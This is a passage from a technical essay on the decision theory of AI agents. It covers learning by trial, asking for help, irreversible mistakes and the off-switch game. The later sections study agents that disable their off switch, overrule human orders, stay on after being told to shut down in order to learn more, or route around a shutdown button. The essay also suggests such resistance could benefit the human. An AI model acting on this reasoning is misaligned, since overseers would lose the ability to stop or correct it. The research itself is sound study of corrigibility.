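An agent that learns by trial can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the usual format succeeds 65% of the time and the new one's true success rate is 80%. An assistant with γ = 0.9 tries the new format because its index, 0.70, is above 0.65. If the first try fails, the index falls to 0.50. If the first succeeds and the second fails, it is 0.63. Both values are below 0.65, so in either case the assistant goes back to the usual format for good. The chance that it gives up within two tries is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%. With γ = 0.99, it gives up that early only if both tries fail, which has a 4% chance.

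Raising γ further makes this less likely but can't rule it out. For any γ below 1, a long enough run of failures brings the index below 65%, and any option that sometimes fails could start with such a run. The assistant is still choosing correctly by its own standards. With γ = 0.9, switching to a format that works 80% of the time would be worth only 0.15/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5 successes to it, and after an early failure it thinks such a good format unlikely.

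Michael Rothschild's 1974 paper on sellers testing prices proved that even an optimal policy can settle on an inferior option with positive probability. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, found that in a more general problem the agent's beliefs eventually settle, but not always on the truth. Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram showed in 1992 that any option an optimal strategy picks has some chance of remaining its choice forever. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, traced this incomplete learning to the discounting of future rewards in a broad class of problems where the Gittins index is optimal.

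The greedy agents described earlier got stuck because each left before it could benefit from a trial, whereas the single agent here never leaves but gets stuck because it gives too little weight to its own future.

### What patience can guarantee

An agent that has endlessly many decisions and counts them all equally shouldn't abandon any option for good. Villar and colleagues note that it must keep trying every option, though it can do so more and more rarely, to bring its average regret down to zero whatever the success rates are. According to Jacko, schools of research differ on this. One requires first that the agent eventually find the better option, while others let the horizon or the discount factor determine how much learning is worth.

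Kelly (1981) showed in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One* that, for options that succeed or fail and look alike at the start, the best policy approaches the "rule of least failures" as γ approaches 1. Under this rule, the agent uses the option with the fewest failures and breaks ties in favour of the one with the most successes, so no number of successes can make up for an extra failure.

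This rule is useful only for the early decisions of a very patient agent. If one option succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%, they take an average of 5 and 2.5 tries per failure, so an agent that followed the rule forever would use the worse option a third of the time. For any γ below 1, the best policy eventually departs from the rule.

Fudenberg and He's paper appeared in November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 generated its proofs. One theorem in it compares an optimal agent with an agent that knew the truth. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the optimal agent's discounted average loss per decision approaches zero, at least as fast as a bound that is the same whatever the truth is. The agent may still get stuck on an inferior option, but the chance of this, weighted by how much it loses, becomes negligible.

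The proof starts with the test-then-commit plan described earlier, using m trials per option. If H is the effective horizon, the agent loses at most an amount proportional to m while testing, and about H/√m afterwards from choosing wrongly. Ignoring constant factors, these losses are equal when m is H^(2/3), and the average loss per decision is then about H^(−1/3), or 0.1 for an effective horizon of 1,000 and 0.01 for one of a million. An optimal agent must do at least as well as this plan, averaged over everything it believes possible.

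Such an agent could still do badly in a case it thought very unlikely, so the rest of the proof assumes that there are finitely many actions and outcomes, and that the agent's initial belief is spread over all possible outcome frequencies. The belief's density must stay within a constant factor, above and below, of a product of Dirichlet distributions, the standard family of beliefs about unknown frequencies. The agent then very probably always gives some weight to possibilities close to the truth.

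Fudenberg and He give an example where patience doesn't help because this assumption fails. Option A really pays ½ every time, and option B pays 1. The agent is 90% sure that A always pays exactly ½ and B always pays 0. It spreads the other 10% evenly over all other possibilities, in most of which A would sometimes pay something other than ½. The agent therefore thinks it can wait for A to pay a different amount before risking B. A never does, and each payment of ½ makes the agent more certain that B is worthless, so it chooses A forever at every γ below 1.

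Even an agent whose belief meets the assumption may try nothing unless it is very patient. In another of their examples, commuters choose between a route with a known average delay of ½ and one whose delay, either 0 or 1, they expect to average ¾. The first trip on the unfamiliar route loses ¼ on average, and no later trip can gain more than ½, so commuters with γ below ⅓ never try it. A tighter calculation shows that they shouldn't try it unless γ is above 16/17, or about 0.94, because even if one trip revealed the route's true average, the expected gain on each later trip would be only 1/64. If nobody tries the route, it stays empty, and a commuter who took it would have no delay.

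The theorem also holds when the person who judges the results has a different horizon from the agent, as long as hers is at least a fixed fraction of the agent's. If hers is much shorter, the agent may spend all the time she cares about on experiments. For example, an assistant that plans for decades could serve a user badly if she needs it for only a month. A high γ therefore has risks, including a possible incentive to resist shutdown, which a later section discusses.

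### Agents that keep putting off a question

An agent with a constant discount factor γ changes its plans only when it learns something new, but people often change theirs without learning anything. Economists model this with hyperbolic discounting, which is steep over short delays and shallow over long ones. A simple version leaves present rewards at full value and multiplies all later ones by one extra factor, such as ½.

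Suppose an agent weighs the human's minutes this way and has 18 decisions left. If it asks now, she spends 12 minutes answering in the present, while most of the benefit comes later. Asking now is worth 3 + ½ × 3 × 17 − 12 = 16.5 minutes to the agent, and asking at the next decision is worth ½ × (3 × 17 − 12) = 19.5, so it waits. It makes the same comparison at each later decision and keeps waiting until, with five decisions left, it no longer sees any point in asking. The human therefore loses the 42 minutes that an immediate question would have gained.

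An agent that can predict its own behaviour does better. With 18 decisions left, it also prefers to wait, but it can work backwards and see that it will ask when 16 are left. It will ask then because another delay would last for several decisions. The human then gains 36 minutes.

The agent described earlier, which doesn't know whether its job is short or long, may also decline to ask at first and then ask later. But unlike the agent that keeps postponing, which has learned nothing new, it has a good reason to change its choice, because the work has continued and that is new evidence about the job's length.

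Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed in 2000 that hyperbolic discounting can also make an agent refuse free information. Suppose the agent must soon decide whether to skip a check. Skipping it would save the human 4 minutes immediately but cause either 6 or 12 minutes of rework later, with equal probability. Looking ahead, the agent gives both the saving and the rework half weight, so it wants its later self to do the check in either case.

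If the agent doesn't find out how long the rework would take, its later self expects 9 minutes, counts them as 4.5 and does the check. If it learns that the rework would take 6 minutes, its later self counts them as 3 and skips the check, which wastes 2 minutes overall. If it learns that the rework would take 12 minutes, its later self still does the check. Finding out therefore wastes 1 minute of the human's time on average. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because the later self won't always make the choice that the agent now considers best. If the designer made the check compulsory, the information would do no harm.

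## When a mistake cannot be undone

In the running example, an agent that is 70% sure the human wants an action should take it without asking if only one decision remains, because asking takes 12 minutes and the answer saves only 3 on average. This assumes the decision matters for only one period. Suppose instead that the agent's last act is to set up a weekly report that the human will receive for 50 weeks, and that each report saves her 10 minutes if she wants it and wastes 10 if she doesn't. The answer is now worth 3 × 50 = 150 minutes, so the agent should ask, even though it will never use the answer again.

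If N decisions remain and the effects of each last K periods, the agent should ask when N × K × v > c, where v is the answer's value per decision per period and c is the cost of asking. A short decision horizon (N) therefore justifies acting without asking only when the consequence horizon (K) is short too. For example, if c = 4v and one decision remains, asking breaks even if the effects last four periods.

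Discounting can hide this difference. A 30% chance of being switched off after each decision is a good reason to discount later decisions by γ = 0.7, but not the effects of this one, because the reports keep arriving after the agent is switched off. An agent that applied the same γ to both would value the answer at no more than 10 minutes, however long the reports continued, and wouldn't ask.

### What makes a mistake irreversible

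The consequence horizon is shorter if the human can undo the action. Suppose she would notice an unwanted report after two weeks and take 5 minutes to cancel it. A mistake then wastes 25 minutes instead of 500, so the answer is worth 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 minutes, and the agent should act without asking. Asking is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than 40 minutes by the time she fixed it.

Sunstein (2008) remarks in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time runs one way and any loss is in a sense permanent. An agent has little need to classify a mistake as reversible or irreversible if it can estimate how much harm the mistake will do before it is repaired and what the repair will require. The extreme case is a mistake that nobody can repair. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026)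 defines an irreversible outcome as a set of states that the agent can't leave and that doesn't contain its goal.

The same paper proves that a planner predicting only the average next state can't avoid such outcomes. For example, if the wind may blow a robot off either side of a narrow bridge, the robot's average position is still the middle of the bridge. Averaging over outcomes can therefore hide the ones that matter most, whereas averaging over reward functions is harmless for an agent that can't learn more.

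### When to refuse instead of asking

In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an assistant about to ship a parcel to an address it stored 60 days ago. Whether it should check the address depends on what is in the parcel. They prove that as the loss from a mistake grows, the best choice can change from going ahead to checking first, and then to refusing without even checking.

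Suppose there is a 30% chance that the address is out of date. Not shipping costs $100, and a check costs $12 and is right 90% of the time. The assistant should ship without checking if a lost parcel would cost less than about $170, check first if it would cost between $170 and $1,800, and refuse to ship if it would cost more. An address that passes the check still has a 4.5% chance of being wrong, which is too much risk for a very valuable parcel. If the check were perfect, checking would be better than refusing however valuable the parcel was.

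Their system applies this reasoning to each action a language-model agent proposes. In tests on simulated phone tasks, it spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, while still approving every safe action and no harmful ones.

### The value of keeping a choice open

An agent can also wait. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied when to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore, if people would learn more about the consequences over time.

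The same reasoning applies to an assistant deciding whether to delete an old archive. Deleting it now saves the owner 2 minutes this month. From next month on, the deletion will save her 10 minutes in total if she never needs the archive (probability 0.7) and waste 10 if she does (probability 0.3). She will know by next month whether she will need it.

| Choice | This month | Later | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
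| Delete now | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Wait, then decide on today's belief | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait, then decide with the new information | 0 | 7 | 7 |

An assistant that ignores the coming information values deleting the archive at 6 minutes and waiting at 4, so it deletes. If it expects the information, it values waiting at 7 minutes and waits. The option value is the difference between these two values of waiting, 3 minutes, which is also the value of an answer in the running example. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, calls option value a value of information conditional on keeping the choice open. He also shows that it has the same formula as a firm's option to postpone an investment.

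Option value is never negative, for the same reason that free information can't hurt an ideal agent, but waiting can still be the wrong choice. If deleting the archive now saved 5 minutes this month, the totals would be 9 for deleting and 7 for waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) argue in *Quasi-Option Value* that an earlier critic had confused option value with the overall gain from waiting, and that Arrow and Fisher never ruled out irreversible acts. They describe option value as a tax that would lead a decision-maker who ignores future information to choose correctly. In the example, a tax of 3 minutes on deletion gives the right choice in both versions. However, working out the right tax requires doing the full analysis first.

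An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis notes that waiting has this value only if there is something to learn. If the information comes only from acting, that is a reason to do something now. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill to find out how much there is. A few exploratory wells may be enough. Similarly, an assistant might delete one folder and see whether anyone misses it. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) adds that some conclusions about option value change when the choice isn't all or nothing.

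An agent making its last decision has no later choices of its own. If it counts only those, it will see no value in waiting and will delete the archive. But its owner or its successor could still decide next month, so the agent should count the options it leaves to them. (Shutdown is an irreversible event for the agent itself, which matters for the later discussion of corrigibility.)

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

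Waiting usually has a drawback too. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026) calculated a limit on useful waiting in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*. Their agent moves along a line with a known reward at one end and an uncertain reward at the other, and the task ends when it takes either one. Until then, the agent measures the uncertain reward at regular intervals, with some random error. Time and movement both reduce its total reward.

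If the error has a standard deviation of σ, then after j measurements the next one can raise the expected value of the better option by at most

σ / √(2πj(j + 1)).

The gain reaches this maximum when the two rewards look equal, and the maximum falls roughly in proportion to 1/j. Let w be the value lost by waiting for one more measurement, and suppose the agent can always reach the reward it prefers while losing at most C. If w is greater than C, further measurements stop being worthwhile once the maximum gain is at most w − C. The proof subtracts C because it assumes, in favor of waiting, that an agent that waits can then reach its reward without losing any value on the way.

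In the worked case, σ is 0.5, w is 0.05 and C is 0.0253, so the threshold is 0.0247. After seven measurements, one more could still gain 0.0267. After eight, one more could gain at most 0.0235, so the agent can ignore all later measurements. A lasting choice can justify many more measurements, but still a limited number. If the chosen reward recurred for 50 periods, the total rewards and measurement errors would both be 50 times larger, and the limit would rise from 8 measurements to 404.

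The best policy may stop well before this limit. The theorem also doesn't apply when the loss from waiting is smaller than the bound on travel, or when measurement accuracy depends on where the agent is. In simulations where measurements were more accurate up close, the agent sometimes moved first towards the reward it currently rated lower, to measure that reward better.

### Why trial and error fails

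These calculations require a probability and a size for each possible loss. An agent in an unfamiliar environment may know neither, and it can't find out by experiment if one failed experiment ruins everything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell in advance which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. Most theories of learning avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any error.

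Help from a mentor who knows the environment can solve the problem. In the models below, the mentor either chooses the agent's action or shows what she would do, and the agent then does it. Asking her for help is therefore deference rather than a query.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The agent has a list of possible models of the world and a probability for each. At every step, it takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a fixed threshold β, such as 95%. It then looks for the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

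To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs. It calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's plans eventually become at least as good as the mentor's, and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a broad class that has not yet happened, the designer can make the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it as low as they want by setting β high enough. The designer doesn't need to describe the event or even think of it.

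The proof uses a "doomsday" model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations made before the event can't distinguish this model from the truth, so with a high enough β, the agent keeps considering it. Any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers.

The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/(k × w), where w is the initial probability of the true model and k is the doomsday model's probability divided by w. If w is 0.1 and k is 0.01, β must be 99.999% to keep the bound at 1%.

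The guarantee depends on the true world being on the agent's list. A list long enough to make this a safe assumption would be far too long for any computer to work through. The results on performance and deferral also describe only what happens eventually, so a designer can't use them to predict how often an agent with 1,000 decisions to make would need help.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

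In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study agents that make a fixed number of decisions and can ask a mentor for help. They multiply together the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each decision, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each one has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor. The goal is for the agent's total risk to approach the mentor's as the horizon grows, while the share of decisions on which it asks for help approaches zero.

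The paper's first result is that, in general, an agent that rarely asks for help cannot reliably avoid catastrophe. Suppose an agent faces a million decisions, spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation that reveal nothing about each other, and asks for help 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds and gets about half of those decisions wrong, or 450,000. In the paper's construction, the average risk of catastrophe from each wrong decision could be only 1 in 40,000. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe would still be about 1 in 77,000, although a mentor who made every decision would be perfectly safe.

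The goal becomes achievable under two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough that the agent could learn it if errors were harmless. The second, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, is that the mentor's choices carry over to similar situations, in the sense that using her choice from a nearby situation adds a risk no greater than a constant times the distance between the two.

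The algorithm uses a standard learning method to predict what the mentor would do, which limits the number of mistakes. Before the agent follows a prediction, it looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help. This limits the harm from each mistake, because the agent acts alone only when the mentor chose the same action in a similar situation.

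The 2025 paper extended the method to environments where an action can permanently change what is possible later. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place, so an agent that ends up in "Hell" counts as having failed for the rest of its run. Both the number of requests and the total reward lost grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Without constants and logarithms, this gives:

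| Features (n) | Requests in a million decisions | Share of decisions | Increase in horizon that halves the share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32,000 | 3.2% | 16 times |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 64 times |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% | 4.2 million times |

When a mistake cannot be undone, a shorter horizon makes an agent ask about a larger share of its decisions, the opposite of its effect on ordinary questions. With one feature, an agent with 100 decisions would ask about roughly 32% of them, ten times the share for an agent with a million. This is because the agent asks to make the present decision safe rather than to improve later ones, and most situations are unfamiliar to an agent that has just started. The longer-lived agent still applies a stricter standard of similarity, because small risks add up over more decisions.

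### Whether caution makes an agent useless

An agent that plans for the worst may never do anything useful. Suppose Cohen and Hutter's agent faces the running example without a mentor. With β at 95%, it has to consider both that she might want the action and that she might not. At worst, acting loses 10 minutes, so the agent always takes the safe default and gives up an average of 4 minutes per decision. It would do the same if an unwanted action wasted only a second, because β measures only probability, not stakes. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

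Sometimes an agent without a mentor has no good strategy. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either follow an existing policy, which gains at most 1 per decision but can lose any amount, or abstain and get 0. If it faces 1,000 decisions, all in very unfamiliar situations, the policy may gain 1 every time or lose 999 every time, and the agent can't tell which. Trying the policy once could lose 999, while never trying it could forgo 1,000. They also prove that if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always tries the policy on its first decision can have an infinite expected loss.

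Cohen and Hutter reply that a pessimistic agent can still be useful if it has a mentor. In the running example, most of the agent's random draws are worlds where she wants the action and a good mentor would take it. The agent therefore soon defers, sees the result and learns to act alone. It can also do better than its mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions, although one earns twice as much as the other. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

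Liaw and Plaut show that caution can work even without a mentor if some situations are familiar. Their algorithm follows the existing policy only in situations close to those where it is known to work, and stops following it wherever evidence shows that it does harm. If the situations come from a fixed distribution, the average loss per decision approaches zero as the horizon grows. The result assumes that abstaining is safe, which is true when an agent leaves an email unsent but not when a surgical robot stops halfway through an operation.

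The objection is therefore strongest for an agent in new territory with nobody to ask. With a mentor, the more practical worry is how often she has to help. Plaut and colleagues suggest first giving the agent a set of past decisions to learn from, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover every kind of situation. They acknowledge that their method isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. Without one, the agent could mistake a new situation for a familiar one and act without asking when it most needs help.

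## Deferring to a human who can stop the agent

A mentor can protect an agent from permanent mistakes only if the agent accepts her decisions, as the algorithms in the last section are designed to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether an agent that could ignore a human would still choose to let her stop it. In their off-switch game, it does so under certain conditions, which later researchers have relaxed one at a time.

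### One action and one off switch

The game has a human, a robot and a single action the robot could take, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot aims to do what is best for her, so both receive the same payoff.

The robot moves first. It can act immediately and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait for her to either let it act or switch it off.

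| Robot's move | Payoff if she chooses "off" | Payoff if she chooses "go ahead" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for her | 0 | U |
| Act immediately | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of its best alternative. If π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, then

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}.

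A rational human allows the action if U is at least zero and presses the switch otherwise. Compared with acting immediately, waiting then avoids every harmful action. Compared with switching itself off, it keeps every good one. The incentive is the smaller of these two benefits:

Δ = min{P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]}.

Neither benefit can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting for a rational human. If it thinks U could be either positive or negative, both benefits are positive and waiting is strictly best. Good's theorem on free information uses the same reasoning. In the running example, the robot is 70% sure that the human wants an action, which saves 10 minutes if wanted and wastes 10 if not. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 3 minutes and keeps an expected gain of 7, so Δ is 3, the value of a perfect answer.

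Greater confidence weakens the robot's incentive to defer but doesn't remove it. Suppose the robot's belief about U is normal with a mean of 4 minutes. If the standard deviation is 10 minutes, Δ is 2.3 minutes. If it is 5, Δ is 0.6 minutes. If it is 2, Δ is only about one second, and almost any reason not to defer would outweigh it.

The result also requires her decision to depend on U. If lightning might stop the robot with some fixed probability, whatever the action was worth, the robot would learn nothing by waiting for it and would sometimes be stopped from taking a good action. The robot would therefore protect itself against lightning but not disable her switch.

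### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose her verdict is right with probability q, whatever her preference, and the agent thinks with probability p that she wants the action, where p is at least one half. With a gain or loss of 10 minutes, the incentive becomes

Δ = 10(q − p).

| How sure the agent is | She is always right | She is right 95% of the time | She is right 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
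| 70% | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 99% | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |

As with a single answer, her verdict is useful only if its reliability exceeds the agent's confidence in its own choice. An agent can ignore an answer, but an agent that defers must accept her verdict, so an unreliable verdict can leave both of them worse off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can determine what it should do and the toddler can't, so the toddler shouldn't have an off switch.

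A constant error rate is a crude model, since people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less rational human. With β at 5 minutes, she allows an action worth 10 minutes 88% of the time and one worth a single minute 55% of the time. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that

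Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess, and π′(U) is how fast her willingness to allow an action rises with its value. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The other term is what it gains from the information in her decisions, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty.

A designer might therefore try to make the robot less sure of what the human wants than its evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, since a robot with no idea what the human wants can't tell which action to propose. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

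Two features of the game make deference unusually attractive. The game has only one round, so a robot that lets her switch it off loses only the present action. Deferring also takes none of her time. If her verdict took 12 minutes, as a question does in the running example, the agent would act without waiting.

### Obedience over many rounds

Suppose the human now gives a verdict before each of many decisions that depend on the same preference, and the agent can follow or ignore it. Her verdicts are right 80% of the time, and her errors are independent. If her first verdict is "no", the agent's confidence that she wants the action falls from 70% to 37%, so it obeys. If her first verdict is "yes", its confidence rises to 90%. A "no" at the next decision then lowers it only to 70%, where acting is still worth an average of 4 minutes, so the agent overrules her.

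In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this process with more actions to choose from. At each step, a human orders the robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot then does whatever it thinks best. Each action has ten features, and its value is a weighted sum of them. Only the human knows the weights, θ. The simulation draws θ at random at the start of each run and draws new features for every action at each step. The robot's actions don't affect later steps.

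The human tends to order better actions but makes mistakes. At the error level used in the simulations, a human choosing between two actions whose values differed by 2 units would order the better one 73% of the time. The robot finds the θ that best explains all the orders so far, then takes the best action under that estimate.

At first the robot obeys almost every order. Milli and colleagues prove that its obedience falls as it learns, until it follows only optimal orders, because its estimate converges on the true θ and it then knows the best action at each step. They also prove that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human never makes a mistake. A less rational human teaches the robot more slowly, but she eventually gains more from its disobedience.

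In this model, the human benefits from the robot's disobedience because the robot ends up knowing her values as well as she does and makes fewer mistakes in applying them. This benefit depends on the robot having the right list of features. In further simulations, a robot missing some features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still learned to choose well. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

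They also designed a check for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it checks whether an estimate of θ based on that order alone would have led it to choose the same action. If the robot has the right features, the actions should nearly always match. If they differ too often, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and obeys from then on. In simulations, this improved results for robots with missing features without worsening them for the others.

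### The problem of fully updated deference

An agent in these models defers because it is uncertain, so once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer. Critics of assistance games call this the problem of fully updated deference. The problem matters before the agent finishes learning, because an agent that expects to learn more has a reason to stay switched on until it has done so.

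Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with an AI that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves two theories. If they are equally likely and have nothing in common, the AI can expect only half of the achievable value, whether it picks one or splits its effort between them. It should therefore let people take over if what they would do is worth more than half of that value by its own standard. With n such theories, the threshold is 1/n, so a very uncertain AI would defer even to people who would achieve only a small share of the value.

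But the AI can also refuse to shut down, find out which theory is right and then act on it. Let h be the value of what people would do without the AI, as a share of the best the AI could achieve with full knowledge, and let d be the share it loses by taking time to learn. Staying on is better whenever 1 − d is greater than h. The number of theories now matters only because it affects how long the AI takes to tell them apart. People who switched the AI off would not make paperclips or staples, so h is close to zero by the AI's standard.

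Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted this limitation. In their game, the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. With another source, they wrote, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an extreme case, in which a sufficiently advanced agent takes its programmers apart to learn everything about them, updates on what it finds and carries on. A reader commenting on that page suggests giving high prior probability to goals that penalize all but a narrow range of outcomes, which would make the agent move in small steps. That seems right, but the caution would last only until the agent had narrowed down the goal.

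Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's designers, disputed the argument in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten reports. Russell said that giving a machine a method for learning values is real progress, just as writing an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing the root of a huge number. Yudkowsky agreed that such a method may be much simpler to specify than the values themselves, but replied that if it leads the AI to the wrong values, it does nothing to make the AI accept shutdown. Russell also maintained that the AI would in the end let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper.

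I think much of this disagreement is about the agent's starting assumptions. If the agent's prior gives some weight to the human's true values and it interprets the evidence correctly, any resistance to shutdown after it learns those values is for her benefit. The paperclip AI is dangerous because its prior gives her true values no weight, so no amount of evidence can teach it those values. An off switch is most useful in this situation.

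### When the agent's model is wrong

Carey's example of a sign error, described earlier, is such a case. The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and Milli don't apply to it because they assume that the robot draws correct conclusions about θ from what it observes. The faulty robot interprets every order through an incorrect reward function, so more orders don't bring it closer to the truth.

Carey also tried rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, the faulty robot shuts down when told to, but a robot with the correct reward function also heads for shutdown to collect the reward, and the human gets nothing from either. A subtler version gives the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. This makes it indifferent to shutdown, so tiny side effects decide what it does. If it would lose a little reward by avoiding the situation where the human can press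 the button, it lets her press it. If it would gain a little, perhaps by reusing the button's hardware for something else, it avoids the button and the human can again expect a loss.

One could answer that the faulty robot is overconfident. If it had allowed for a possible sign error, it would have treated an order to shut down as evidence of one. Carey replies that the designers would then have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is far beyond any computer. He similarly argues that Milli and colleagues' check for missing features guards against some kinds of error but leaves the system incorrigible when others occur. He would rather rely on one small, verified component that makes the robot obey shutdown commands, although his examples show that a robot may still find a way around it.

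Arbital proposes a more ambitious goal, an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it. Such an agent would treat its own formula for learning from people as possibly mistaken, and would let its programmers correct it even when it calculates that they are wrong. Ordinary uncertainty doesn't have this effect, because the agent averages over the possibilities and takes the action with the highest expected value. Arbital suggests that this attitude might have a simple core that doesn't depend on the details of human values. None of these works has yet expressed that core mathematically, and testing for it would be hard, since an agent that seems corrigible when weak might behave differently when it becomes more capable.

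### Told to stop with 99 rounds left

The off-switch result can fail when the game has more than one round, even with a correct model and a rational human. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a game with 100 rounds and two possible actions. In each round, the agent can act, propose an action, do nothing or shut down for good. The human can tell it to shut down but can't force it to.

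Suppose the agent proposes one of two actions in the first of 100 rounds, and the human tells it to shut down. It correctly concludes that she doesn't want that action. If there were only one round, it would shut down, but 99 remain and it hasn't asked about the other action. If that action is equally likely to save her 10 minutes every round or waste 10 minutes every round, proposing it next is worth ½ × 10 × 99 = 495 minutes on average, while shutting down is worth nothing. So the agent stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the other action in the next.

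The agent behaves this way partly because the human has only two replies. "Shut down" can mean either "not that action" or "stop altogether", and the agent picks the reading that leaves it something useful to do. Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the agent on. A rational human now says "wait" if the other action would help her, and "shut down" only if nothing the agent could do is worthwhile, so an agent told to shut down has nothing to gain by staying on.

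The repair requires her to know what else the agent could offer. Suppose when the other action is good, there is a 5% chance she overlooks it and says "shut down" instead of "wait". After hearing "shut down", the agent still gives the other action a 4.8% chance of being good. Over 99 rounds, a proposal that takes no time is worth about 47 minutes on average, so the agent stays on. With only one round remaining, it would be worth less than half a minute, which is less than the time even a short question would take.

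Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes when they judge longer plans. The agent could instead ask about each small step just before taking it, since small steps are easier to judge. A reader commented on their post that this isn't always true, giving the example of approving individual bits that an AI sends over the internet. Asking also takes up the person's time in every round. A household robot that asked whether to shut down before picking up each mug would be safe but practically useless, so the best agent will sometimes act without asking.

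They are somewhat reassured by how these agents fail. An agent that ignores "shut down" in their game typically pauses or proposes something else, and is unlikely to carry out the action the human has just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and working out how much is enough to prevent catastrophe. This is reasonable for agents with a roughly correct model of the human. But Carey's faulty robot doesn't pause, and a shutdown button is supposed to catch that kind of failure.

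### Agents that don't want to learn, or can't trust what they hear

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) returns to the one-round game and doubts that real agents will meet the assumptions the game shares with Good's theorem. Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes, and others let an agent hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Agents that follow either kind of theory sometimes prefer to avoid free information because it might mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so an agent may have reason to turn down information that it might update on incorrectly.

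Such an agent wouldn't necessarily fight its off switch. In the running example, suppose the agent looks only at the worst case. If the human's verdicts are always right, acting could lose 10 minutes and deferring can't lose any, so the agent defers. If she sometimes makes mistakes, deferring could also lose 10 minutes, so the agent switches itself off, which can't lose any. That makes it useless but not dangerous, at least where doing nothing is safe. Neth's criticism of the proof still stands, because the proof no longer guarantees that these agents will defer.

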